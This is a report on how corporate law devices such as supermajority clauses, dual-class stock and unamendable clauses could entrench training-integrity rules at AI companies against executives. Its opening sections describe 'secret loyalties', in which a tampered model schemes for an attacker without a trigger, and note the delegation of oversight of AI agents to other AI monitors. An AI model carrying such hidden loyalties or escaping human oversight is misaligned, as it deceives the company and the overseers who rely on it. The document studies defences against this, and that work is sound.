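# Supermajority rules, golden shares and unamendable clauses as precedents for entrenching rules at AI companies

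## What it means to entrench a rule, and whom it must bind

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than the same body's ordinary rules. Constitutions entrench rights and forms of government by requiring more than a simple majority to amend them, and companies entrench provisions on voting, takeovers and board seats in much the same way. Entrenchment is particularly relevant to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) because some of their most important safety rules restrain the people who run the company, and those people can usually rewrite company rules.

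A training-integrity policy is such a rule. It specifies who may change a model's training data, rewards or goals, and what approvals and records are required, so that nobody can secretly give the model aims of their own. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call the most serious form of this tampering a "secret loyalty", in which a model schemes for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger phrase. They think current models lack the ability to do this but may gain it in the near future. They count the company's own executives among the possible attackers, since executives often have authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. Their evidence is by analogy with the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, and they cite no case of an executive who subverted a model.

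### A sample policy

Suppose that a company adopts the following three clauses.

> 1. Nobody may change a model's training goals, or the rewards and data that serve them, until two named people, neither of whom reports to the other, have approved the change in writing.
> 2. The company records every such change, its purpose and its approvers in a log that nobody can alter or erase.
> 3. An outside auditor with access to the log and the training systems checks each year whether the company has followed clauses 1 and 2, and reports to the board.

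The clauses condense measures that Banerjee and Aarne recommend: approval by several people before anyone modifies a dataset or deploys a model, tamper-proof logs, and audits throughout development. The audits are the hardest to carry out. An auditor can check a finished model against the approved version by comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the files. But a model changes constantly during training, so it has no stable fingerprint to compare, and the auditor has to rely on the log.

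"Named people" means human beings. This now matters because two AI programs could satisfy a clause that required only "two approvals". In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe how AI companies are passing the review of AI agents' work to other AI agents. They calculate from Anthropic's own reporting that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Senior staff still decide whether to go ahead with a large training run or a release, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating those decisions too.

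Any such policy also has limits. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, argues that governance might be able to handle loyalties a company states openly, but that secret ones call for technical solutions because they are designed to evade oversight. Entrenching the sample policy would keep in force the approvals and records that make tampering harder to carry out and easier to trace, but it would not detect a tampered model.

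The three clauses are an obstacle for an engineer, but they may not be one for the chief executive who issued them, because he or she can issue a new version tomorrow with different approvers or none.

### Who can change which company rule

How easily executives can do this depends on where the policy sits in the company's hierarchy of documents. Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where the law sets four ranks in that hierarchy.

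The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the highest of a company's governing documents. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, and the stockholders then vote. A law-school casebook on the open platform H2O explains that stockholders therefore cannot initiate a charter amendment, that the board cannot complete one alone, and that approval normally requires a majority of all outstanding shares. Requiring both approvals gives little protection if the same people control both, as founders do when they dominate the board and also control most of the votes.

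Stockholders can always amend the bylaws, and section 109 of Delaware's corporation law, as published by FindLaw, lets the charter give directors the same power without taking it from stockholders. Most charters do so, according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109*, so at most companies the board could still change the sample policy if it were moved from a management handbook into the bylaws. The law article *Governance by Contract* finds that Delaware gives stockholders a narrower power over bylaws than it gives the board, and that stockholders therefore cannot effectively restrain the bylaws a board adopts.

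Board resolutions rank below the bylaws, and a few directors can repeal them. Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code, a board acts by majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. On a board of nine, the usual quorum is five, so three directors can repeal a resolution if only five attend. The bylaws may lower the quorum to one third of the board, and then two directors can be enough. But the same section lets the charter or the bylaws require a larger vote, so a company can leave a policy in a board resolution and still make it hard to repeal.

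Management policy ranks lowest. Section 122 of the Delaware Code makes an officer's delegated authority subject to section 141(a), which puts the company's business under the board's direction. The directors can therefore overrule a management policy at any time. Until they do, the executives who issued it can change it without a vote or notice to the stockholders.

An ordinary policy does not bind anyone who can amend it. An executive who wants to do something the policy forbids can amend it first and then act. If an amendment takes only one signature, that signature is all the executive needs. The policy still binds everyone further down, and a published policy also weakly constrains executives, because they lose trust if they drop it publicly. That constraint disappears if nobody outside the company learns of the change.

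Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main statement on catastrophic risk, shows how much a sincere and public policy can change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version, which it described as a voluntary framework. The company now publishes risk reports, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that these allow Anthropic to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. By July 2026 the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). None of this was a breach, and Anthropic made the change openly and explained it. Management could not change the policy alone, since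 changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board. But consultation did not give the Trust a veto.

### The five parts of an entrenched rule

A higher rank helps only with the procedure for change. An entrenched rule has four other parts, and a weakness in any of them can undo the rest. The table applies all five parts to the sample policy as management would ordinarily issue it.

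| Part | What it settles | The sample policy as an ordinary management policy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | What the rule requires | The three clauses |
| Procedure for change | Who must agree before the text changes, and by what vote | The executives who issued it |
| Guardian | Who has power to refuse a change or to enforce the rule | Nobody, unless the board steps in |
| Interpreter | Who decides what the words mean in a disputed case | The executives, or lawyers who report to them |
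| Remedy | What happens after a breach | Whatever discipline the executives choose |

People easily overlook the interpreter because they assume that clear wording needs no interpretation. *Salama v. Simon*, a 2024 case in the Delaware Courts, concerned a charter provision under which "a majority of the voting power of all of the outstanding shares" could increase the number of authorized shares. The company told its stockholders that the increase would pass if more shares voted for it than against. A stockholder sued, citing the charter, and the defendants cited a subsection of the Delaware statute. Although both sides had read the same provision, a judge had to decide which vote the amendment needed. Under the sample policy, an executive would make that kind of decision.

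Remedies can also be weaker than they look. Delaware law lets companies ratify certain defective corporate acts after the fact. Stockholders must vote on the ratification mainly when a statute, charter, bylaw or agreement required their approval for the original act. Otherwise, the board can generally cure the defect by itself. A designer who wants a breach to have consequences must write them into the rule and specify who may waive them.

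Lawyers have four main devices for strengthening the procedure or the guardian. A supermajority clause raises the vote needed for a change, for instance from one half to two thirds or 80%. Dual-class stock gives one class of shares more votes per share than another, so its holders can outvote people who own more of the company. A golden share gives its holder, often a government, a veto or other special power over specified decisions, whatever the share is worth. An unamendable clause forbids any amendment to a provision.

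These devices fail in three ways, which the sample policy can illustrate. Reinterpretation changes what a rule requires while its words stay the same. For example, the company might decide that a "change to training goals" does not include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, so that clause 1 no longer covers most of the work. A workaround achieves the forbidden result by means the rule does not cover. Executives might give the model new aims through the standing instructions it receives in use, or have an affiliate that never adopted the policy do the training. Deliberate unbinding openly removes or loosens a rule through the procedure for changing it, as when a board votes to delete clause 3. Unbinding is often legitimate, since rules go out of date. The other two are harder to catch because the text outsiders can read stays the same.

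### Binding oneself and binding others

The usual theory of such arrangements starts with a story from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster built a general account of self-binding on this story. A person binds himself by making one decision now in order to make a later decision more likely, and the first decision must set off some causal process in the outside world. A smoker who only resolves more firmly to quit does not meet that condition. Elster called this a "decision to decide" and expected little of it. A training-integrity policy that executives adopt for themselves and can amend on their own falls into the same category.

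Elster also suggested in 1979 that some democratic institutions, such as periodic elections and independent central banks, were ways for a society to bind itself. He later thought he had taken the idea too seriously. In the preface and acknowledgments to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits this change to his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds the remark too stark, but more accurate than the idea that constitution writers are mainly binding themselves.

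*Ulises revisitado*, a self-critical article by Elster in Spanish translation, gives persuasive examples of constitution-makers binding others rather than themselves. Elster recalls that Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles while the French constituent assembly was meeting there in 1789. The assembly responded in the constitution of 1791 by barring the executive from bringing troops within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature without its consent, a restriction the king had no part in making. Elster then imagines an assembly in which 51% favour strong property rights and fear that they will soon be outnumbered. They use their bare majority to require a 67% vote to undo the protection, which binds their opponents and successors. He accepts that some assemblies do bind themselves, as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–1990 did when it created a constitutional court with power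 to strike down parliament's own laws.

Elster's doubt about whether a society can bind itself applies less to companies. An individual can give up control to an outside institution, for example by putting an inheritance into a certificate that he cannot cash for a year. Elster argues that a society mostly cannot do this, because only international bodies with powers of enforcement are external to it. A company has courts, regulators, auditors and contracts outside it, and can give the power of refusal to someone its executives do not control.

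That person is the guardian, whose job is largely to refuse orders. The chapter on constitutions in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens with a passage from Spinoza, who held that ministers fully obey their king when they refuse a command that contravenes the fundamental laws, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied. In an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In a company, the executives who adopted the policy may be the same people who later want it lifted, and they may have a plausible reason for the change. A guardian who has to judge their sincerity will often get it wrong. It is easier to follow a fixed procedure and check whether the required people agreed in the required way.

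### Protecting leaders and protecting rules

Entrenchment mostly binds others, so it matters who they are. Companies often entrench rules that protect their leaders from outsiders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes the arrangements in Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters. Once most of them and their special shares are gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors in any one year.

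Such protections may serve a safety policy indirectly, by keeping out investors who would scrap it for profit. But they don't stop the protected leaders from scrapping it, and they may make it harder for anyone else to remove leaders who do. The name of a device doesn't show what it protects, since a two-thirds requirement can protect either the sample policy or the directors' seats. An assessment has to establish whose consent a change requires, and whether those are the people the rule restrains. If the founders control both the board and a majority of the votes, then under the ordinary amendment procedure, changing a charter clause that contains all three parts of the sample policy requires only their consent.

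## Requiring a larger vote: supermajority clauses in company charters

Founders with 50.1% of the votes would need other shareholders' support if the charter required more than a simple majority. They would need another 16.6% of all votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, or another 29.9% to reach 80%.

### What Delaware law allows

By default, amending a Delaware charter requires a majority of all outstanding stock and a majority of any class that has the right to vote separately. Section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware Code allows a charter to require a larger vote of the stock, of one class or series of stock, or of the directors for any corporate action.

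Under section 242(b)(4) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company can alter or repeal a supermajority clause only by the larger vote that the clause itself requires. This stops holders of 51% of the votes from first deleting an 80% requirement and then amending the rule it protected. The protection applies even if the charter doesn't mention it.

The same protection covers charter clauses that require a larger vote of directors. Suppose a charter says that seven of nine directors must approve any change to the sample training-integrity policy. The board can then propose removing that requirement only if seven directors agree, so any three can block the proposal. A larger board vote may suit a policy that needs revising too often for a stockholder vote. Section 242(b)(4) covers only clauses in the charter, so it does not protect a larger board vote set in the bylaws.

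A requirement for a larger stockholder vote generally belongs in the charter too. In *Frechter v. Zier*, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, struck down a bylaw that required two thirds of the outstanding voting stock to remove a director. The statute lets holders of a majority of the shares remove directors and does not say that a bylaw may provide otherwise. Zeberkiewicz and Norman's *Frechter v. Zier* (2020) treats the opinion as guidance on which supermajority provisions a company must put in its charter. K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Decision Invalidating Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw Has Broad Implications* (2017) warns that the ruling casts doubt on any bylaw that requires a larger stockholder vote than the statute sets.

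Supermajority clauses usually apply to charter amendments, bylaw amendments, mergers and the removal of directors. A hostile buyer would take control through these decisions, so most of the clauses protect the board. Some clauses also cover other decisions. For example, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports that Weatherford International needed 75% approval to move its incorporation to Texas in 2026 and fell short. A company that wanted to protect only the sample policy could require the larger vote to amend the charter clause that contains it and leave the removal of directors at a simple majority.

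### Thresholds, turnout and blocking stakes

Many supermajority clauses set the threshold as a share of all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If the threshold is *q* and turnout is *t*, both as shares of all outstanding votes, a proposal needs at least *q*/*t* of the votes cast. A two-thirds threshold at 80% turnout requires 83.3% of the votes cast. An 80% threshold at 78% turnout would require 102.6%, so the proposal fails even if everyone who votes supports it.

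| Threshold, as a share of all votes | Support needed at 90% turnout | At 80% turnout | At 70% turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Over 55.6% | Over 62.5% | Over 71.4% |
| Two thirds | 74.1% | 83.3% | 95.2% |
| 75% | 83.3% | 93.8% | Cannot pass |
| 80% | 88.9% | 100% | Cannot pass |

If a measure needs a share *q* of all votes, holders with more than 1 − *q* can block it at any turnout. That means more than a third of all votes when the threshold is two thirds, and more than 20% when it is 80%. If a share *t* of all votes is cast, opponents need only more than *t* − *q*, because absent votes count against the proposal. They need more than 13.3% of all votes with a two-thirds threshold and 80% turnout, and more than 5% with an 80% threshold and 85% turnout.

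These are percentages of votes, which may differ from percentages of shares. Under section 212(a) of the Delaware Code, if some shares carry more votes than others, any required proportion of the stock means that proportion of the votes.

Turnout also changes when a company lists its shares. A private company with a few large investors can usually collect nearly every vote, so a two-thirds clause requires little more than two thirds of the votes cast. After a listing, some shares pass to small investors who never vote, so the same clause requires a larger proportion of the votes cast.

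### The same threshold at different companies

How hard a charter is to amend depends on who holds the votes as well as on the threshold. Suppose an amendment needs a fraction *q* of all votes, executives hold a fraction *h* and support it, and the other holders turn out at a rate *r*. The amendment then needs (*q* − *h*) / (*r*(1 − *h*)) of the votes that the other holders cast.

Justia's *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, a summary of a Delaware case, describes a company whose chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes and whose charter required 66⅔% to amend certain provisions. If three quarters of the other votes were cast, an amendment he supported would need about 46% of those cast. An amendment he opposed could not pass, since everyone else together held only about 51%.

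At a company with no large shareholder and the same three-quarters turnout, the same clause would require 89% of the votes cast, and executives with few shares could not block anything on their own. The clause would not restrain executives who held 70% of the votes.

Anyone assessing a clause meant to bind executives should therefore compare the executives' share of the votes with both the threshold *q* and 1 − *q*. If they hold at least *q*, they can weaken the rule alone. If they hold more than 1 − *q*, they can stop others from strengthening it. Raising the threshold reduces the first risk and increases the second. At 80%, executives with 21% of the votes could veto any improvement to the sample policy, much as Volkswagen's 80% rule gives the German state of Lower Saxony a veto. Executives can also gain or lose these powers when founders sell shares or the company issues new ones.

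### Charters that nobody could amend

Low turnout can leave a company unable to change a clause that almost all voting shareholders want to change. The oil refiner Phillips 66 proposed a charter amendment that needed the support of 80% of its outstanding shares. The board recommended it and more than 98% of the votes cast were in favour, but it failed. Turnout on the amendment must therefore have been below 81.6%.

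Hirst's *Frozen Charters* (2017) traces such failures to a change in the rules for brokers. Many investors who hold shares through a broker never say how to vote them. These uninstructed shares averaged about 10% of the total in Hirst's sample, and made up 16% at Phillips 66. Brokers could once vote them on governance proposals, and generally followed management, but in 2012 the New York Stock Exchange stopped them from doing so on charter and bylaw amendments. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) describes this change as one of a series of restrictions, approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that apparently aimed to protect investors from brokers who might not share their interests.

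The change had little effect on votes decided by the proportion of votes cast, such as director elections. It mattered far more for charter amendments, because uninstructed shares still counted in the total but no longer produced votes in favour. It also gave some insiders what Hirst calls a de facto veto in contested votes. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since lower turnout reduces the stake opponents need to block a proposal.

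Hirst examined the three years after the change and found 63 charter amendments that failed despite receiving at least 90% of the votes cast. He calculated that 54 of them would have passed if brokers could still have voted. To include companies that had not attempted an amendment, he compared their voting requirements with their turnout in director elections. He estimated that the change had left 13% to 15% of American corporations unable to amend some part of their charters.

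He also looked for benefits of the new rule, which could stop brokers from pushing through a measure that most stockholders opposed. He found no charter amendment in those years where it had done so, and he estimated that it would do so at only 0.1% of companies.

The count of 54 assumes, as Hirst acknowledges, that other stockholders would have voted the same way under the old rule. The 13–15% figure is less certain because it is projected from turnout at other votes. Hirst also disclosed that he had been associate director of the Shareholder Rights Project, whose clients had pressed Phillips 66 and many of the other companies for the amendments. But the basic finding rests on simple arithmetic, and more recent votes fit it.

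Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports 47 proposals by management in 2026 to remove supermajority rules at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies. Of these, 57% passed, which implies about 20 failures. All but one of the failed proposals had support from a majority of the outstanding shares, which is enough to pass under Delaware's default rule. The law firm attributes the low passage rate to strict thresholds.

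Such a freeze would stop executives from weakening the sample policy, but it would also keep the company from fixing a clause that no longer fit how it trained models, even if the board, the auditor and nearly every voting stockholder agreed.

### Supermajority rules and firm value

Investors have long suspected that supermajority clauses protect managers at stockholders' expense. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, tested a version of that belief. They started from 24 governance provisions that a research organisation tracked at American companies and built an entrenchment index from six:

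- staggered boards
- limits on stockholders' power to amend bylaws
- supermajority requirements for mergers
- supermajority requirements for charter amendments
- poison pills, which dilute a hostile bidder's stake
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover

Between 1990 and 2003, companies with more of these provisions had lower valuations at each step up the Entrenchment Index, and their shares earned abnormally low returns. The index became a standard research tool. Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015) lists the studies that had used it by then.

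The main objection is that low company value may be a cause of the provisions rather than a result of them. A low share price makes a takeover more likely, so managers of weak companies have more reason to want protection. The index also combines supermajority rules with quite different devices, so its overall result cannot show the effect of supermajority rules alone.

Cremers, Masconale and Sepe later examined a much longer period, 1978 to 2008, in *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance*. They found that protections requiring stockholders' approval, including staggered boards and supermajority rules for charter amendments, were associated with higher rather than lower firm value. This is also a correlation, but it weakens any claim that these clauses generally reduce firm value.

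An older study, Bhagat and Jefferis's *Voting power in the proxy process* (1991), took more account of how companies come to adopt such provisions. It showed that ownership structure affects whether a company enacts an antitakeover amendment. Investors can therefore anticipate the amendment, so part of its effect may already be in the share price when the company announces it. After correcting for this, the study still found that enacting an amendment reduced stockholders' wealth by a statistically significant amount.

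None of these studies isolates the effect of a clause that protects a safety rule, and all of them measure outcomes for stockholders. A training-integrity policy might be worth having even if it lowered the share price. The research is more useful for predicting how investors will react, since the older findings helped establish the view that good governance means fewer supermajority clauses.

### Pressure to remove the clauses

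That view still influences votes. Only a board can start a charter amendment, so a stockholder who dislikes a supermajority clause in the charter can only ask the board to remove it. Average support for such requests in 2026 was 56.4% according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) and about 56% according to *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026), which also reports that seven of the 14 requests that reached a vote won a majority.

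Both the number of requests and their support have fallen. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025) counted 43 requests filed by the end of June 2025, and Westcott, writing for the same firm, counted 35 a year later. *Proxy Season Recap* (Sasfai, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) gives support figures for both years, although its 2026 average predates the end of the season.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
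|---|---|---|
| Stockholder requests filed by 30 June (Alliance Advisors; Westcott) | 43 | 35 |
| Average support for stockholder requests (Sasfai and colleagues) | 71.9% | 59.1% |
| Management proposals to remove supermajority rules (Cooley) | 70 | 47 |
| Average support for management proposals (Cooley) | 80% | 77% |
| Share of management proposals that passed (Cooley) | 70% | 57% |

Support may have fallen for reasons other than investors coming to like these clauses. Only 14 requests reached a vote in 2026, so a few companies can change the average a lot. Across all governance topics, Westcott also counts only eight proposals that won a majority without board opposition in 2026, down from 24 in 2025. Cooley thinks management proposals dropped because many of the larger companies under the most pressure have already removed their clauses.

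The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike left a stockholder's request for simple majority voting off its ballot, saying the request conflicted with the company's own resolution, which asked stockholders to ratify the existing supermajority provisions. Only 14.2% of the votes supported the company's resolution.

A newly listed AI company with a supermajority clause should expect similar objections, though they may have little effect at first. Proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote, often object to governance provisions that companies adopt when they list. Cooley reports that one adviser, ISS, opposed 36.2% of director nominees at companies listed since 2016, compared with 11.6% across the Russell 3000. Directors at the newer companies still averaged nearly 93% support, which Cooley attributes partly to concentrated ownership.

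Stockholders may also lose their usual way of making these requests. In August 2026 Cooley expected the SEC to propose rescinding Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that lets stockholders put proposals in a company's voting materials. Without the rule, stockholders could still vote against directors who defended an unpopular clause.

### What a drafter has to decide

A supermajority clause can set its threshold as a share of all outstanding votes or of the votes cast. A share of outstanding votes is hard for executives to reach, and it gets harder as turnout falls. A share of votes cast avoids this problem but may add little protection when turnout is low. At 80% turnout, two thirds of the votes cast is 53.3% of all outstanding votes. Below 75% turnout, it is less than half, so Delaware's default rule, which requires a majority of outstanding stock, is stricter.

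A charter could instead require both a majority of all outstanding votes and 80% of the votes cast. Absent holders alone could not block a proposal if turnout exceeded 50%. Section 242(b)(4) less clearly protects this clause in full, because 80% of the votes cast exceeds the statutory vote only at some levels of turnout. The drafter should therefore state that the clause can be changed only by the same combined vote.

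The charter should also state explicitly what base the vote is measured against, to avoid a dispute like *Salama v. Simon* over whether a majority of votes cast is enough. Under a new paragraph of section 242, effective from 1 August 2026, a listed company's clause that lets a majority of the stock change the number of authorized shares generally does not displace the lower votes-cast requirement unless it says so expressly. The paragraph covers only a narrow set of amendments, but a drafter cannot assume that a court will read a general reference to "a majority of the stock" as requiring the stricter vote.

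A company can require a separate vote that excludes the people the rule restrains. Section 144 of the Delaware Code protects certain transactions with a controlling stockholder from legal challenge if disinterested stockholders approve them by a majority of votes cast and other conditions are met. A charter could similarly require that any change to the sample policy win a majority of the votes not held by executives, founders or their affiliates, in addition to the statutory vote.

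Recent votes on leaving Delaware suggest how much difference this could make. Cooley studied 26 companies that had asked stockholders since 2024 to approve a move to Nevada or Texas, and 88% of the proposals passed. If insiders voted all their shares in favour, average support among other stockholders was 43%, and 30% at companies with a controlling stockholder. Many of those moves would probably have failed if they had needed separate approval from outsiders.

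Requiring a separate majority that excludes the founders' votes also adjusts to changes in ownership, unlike a fixed threshold. If founders hold 70% of the votes, a 75% threshold requires them to win only another 5% of the total, while a majority of the other holders' votes is more than 15%. The clause must define affiliates carefully, since founders may hold votes through trusts or have agreements with friendly investors. It should also require the company to publish the separate count. Even then, the clause would only prevent the founders from weakening the policy without outside support. They could still block a stronger version, because the statutory vote includes their shares.

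Min (2021) explains in *Shareholder Voice in Corporate Charter Amendments* that stockholder apathy is normally a reason to doubt that a vote restrains managers. But when an amendment needs a high percentage of all outstanding votes, apathy blocks good and bad amendments alike.

Changes to voting practice may reduce the problem. Hirst favours proportional voting, in which brokers vote uninstructed shares in the same proportions as instructed ones. The Texas Stock Exchange proposed such a rule in May 2026, according to Westcott. If proportional voting raised turnout from 80% to 90%, a two-thirds clause would need 74.1% of the votes cast instead of 83.3%. Exxon Mobil instead lets small investors give a standing instruction to vote with the board. Critics objected that this could lock in a block of votes for management. Either change would make it easier to pass a needed repair, but also easier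 for executives to weaken a rule that low turnout had protected.

A drafter can deal with the problem more directly by writing a fallback into the original clause. If an amendment wins 90% of the votes cast but misses the threshold because of turnout, the company could hold a second vote six months later that requires only a majority of all outstanding votes. The amendment should still need separate approval from shareholders who aren't executives or founders. Otherwise founders with 50.1% of the votes could pass it alone the second time, and at low turnout their own votes might supply most of the 90% needed the first time.

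## Giving some shares more votes: dual-class stock

Many founders of large technology companies control half the votes without owning half the shares, usually through dual-class stock. Founders and other insiders keep shares with more votes, often called Class B, while the public buys Class A shares with one vote each. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that about 10% of American companies going public in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35% in 2025. Most of the companies that have recently gone public with dual-class stock are venture-backed technology companies that still have their founders.

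### How few shares make a majority

Suppose each high-vote share carries *k* votes, every other share carries one, and high-vote shares make up a fraction *x* of the total. The holders of high-vote shares outvote everyone else when *kx* is greater than 1 − *x*, or equivalently when *x* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, they need just over 1/11 of all shares, or 9.1%. With twenty, they need just over 1/21, or 4.8%.

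The same calculation gives the holding that would meet a supermajority threshold.

| Share of all votes | Shares needed at ten votes each | Shares needed at twenty votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Over 9.1% | Over 4.8% |
| Two thirds | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 28.6% | 16.7% |

A two-thirds clause therefore does not restrain a founder who owns a sixth of the company in ten-vote shares.

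According to 2023 company filings cited in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023), Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 51.3% of the votes at its parent company with less than 12% of the equity. Mark Zuckerberg held 61.1% of the votes at Facebook's parent company with 13% of the equity.

### Conversion and sunset clauses

Charters commonly stop founders from selling their extra votes. In a typical clause, from the filings site CapEdge, each high-vote Class B share converts into one Class A share on any transfer, paid or unpaid.

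Conversion reduces the number of high-vote shares over time, but it can also strengthen a founder who doesn't sell. In a company with 1,000 shares, for example, a founder might own 100 ten-vote shares and a group of early investors another 100, with the other 800 shares carrying one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 of the 2,800 votes, or 35.7%. If the investors sell, their shares convert to one vote each and the total drops to 1,900 votes, so the founder has 52.6% of the votes without having bought any shares.

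A sunset clause converts all the high-vote shares at once. It can have three kinds of trigger:

- a date, such as the seventh anniversary of the listing
- an ownership level, such as the founder's holding falling below 5% of all shares
- an event, such as the founder's death or departure from the company

Founders can often avoid triggering a sunset clause that ends their extra votes when they sell shares or resign, because they decide for themselves whether to do either. Kim and Michaely, whose study Adams and Ferreira summarise, found sunset clauses at two thirds of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015. Most of the triggers depended on share transfers or ownership levels, and only 15% of the companies had moved to a single class by the end of the period. Kim and Michaely suggest triggers that controllers cannot manipulate, such as the founder's age or a periodic vote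 by holders of the low-vote shares.

A time-based sunset also takes effect whatever the founder does. However, founders who control the board and most of the votes could amend the charter to postpone it. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, asks SpaceX to end its high-vote shares within seven years of listing unless the holders of each class vote to extend them. A separate vote of the low-vote Class A shares is essential because, if all shares voted together, founders could use their extra votes to extend the arrangement. A drafter should require the same separate vote for any amendment to the sunset clause.

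### The argument over founder control

Defenders of dual-class stock say it lets founders pursue projects that take years to pay off. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao in which a manager chooses between a project whose quality is soon clear and a more valuable one that looks worse at first. With one vote per share, disappointing early results can set off a fight for control, so the manager has reason to pick the less valuable project. High-vote shares remove that pressure, but they also protect a manager who is bad at the job.

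Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, offer the example of Alphabet, whose founders kept funding the AI laboratory DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo for years while analysts pressed for higher profits. A costly safety policy might need protection from similar pressure. Sonnenfeld and Tian also argue that a dominant stockholder supervises hired managers better than millions of scattered investors can. This argument is weak when the dominant stockholder is also the chief executive, because there is no separate manager to supervise.

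Sonnenfeld and Tian reject date-based sunsets as arbitrary. They say that among the ten dual-class companies with the best performance over two decades, more than half had controllers who stayed beyond 20 years, and all of those controllers did better after their first ten years than during them. But a sample of the ten best performers leaves out controllers whose judgment failed. Sonnenfeld and Tian acknowledge such failures, citing Sumner Redstone's final years in control of Viacom, and say that dual-class stock does not suit most companies.

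The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel have made the best-known case against perpetual dual-class stock. Petrucci, in *The Contractual Limits of Control*, summarises their view that its harms grow over time and that date-based sunsets can limit them. The founder best suited to lead a young company may not be the best choice 20 years later. Controllers also have a reason to keep the structure after it stops being useful, because they enjoy the benefits of control but share its costs with everyone else.

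Those incentives get worse as the founder's stake shrinks, so Bebchuk and Kastiel have given particular attention to controllers who own a small minority of the equity. A controller who owns a fraction of a company bears only that fraction of any loss in its value. Suppose a decision brings the controller a private benefit of $1 million. A controller who owns 50% comes out ahead if the decision costs the company less than $2 million, while one who owns 5% comes out ahead if it costs less than $20 million. The private benefit could be money, but it could also be an AI model that secretly served the controller's interests.

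The evidence that dual-class stock keeps chief executives in office is weaker than critics might expect. Adams and Ferreira report a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman that compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Acquisitions explained the whole gap, because buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. About 7% of chief executives in each group resigned or lost their jobs for other reasons each year, and the rate did not vary with the chief executive's voting power. That 7% includes voluntary resignations, so it doesn't show that anyone could have removed a controlling founder who wanted to stay.

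### Value over a company's life

Studies conflict on how dual-class stock affects company value, partly because dual-class companies have changed. Adams and Ferreira describe an analysis by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter of 2,622 American companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, 253 of them dual-class. The dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to earnings than the others, both at listing and for the next five years. Their later stock returns were not abnormally low, which suggests that investors had already accounted for the dual-class structure in the price they paid.

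More recent work finds that the effect depends on a company's age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class companies. They measured value by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies averaged 3.20 and their matches 2.81, a premium of about 14%. After controls, the dual-class companies kept a higher q through the sixth year, but from the seventh their q was about 0.2 lower than that of their matches.

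Only companies run by founders younger than 49, the sample's median age, had the early premium. The later discount was concentrated at companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the ownership had widened, as one would expect from Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument.

Kim and Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young dual-class companies traded at a premium of roughly 9% to single-class companies, then lost more value as they matured. When mature companies announced a move to a single class, their shares had an abnormal return of 4.4%, while the same announcement had no effect at young companies.

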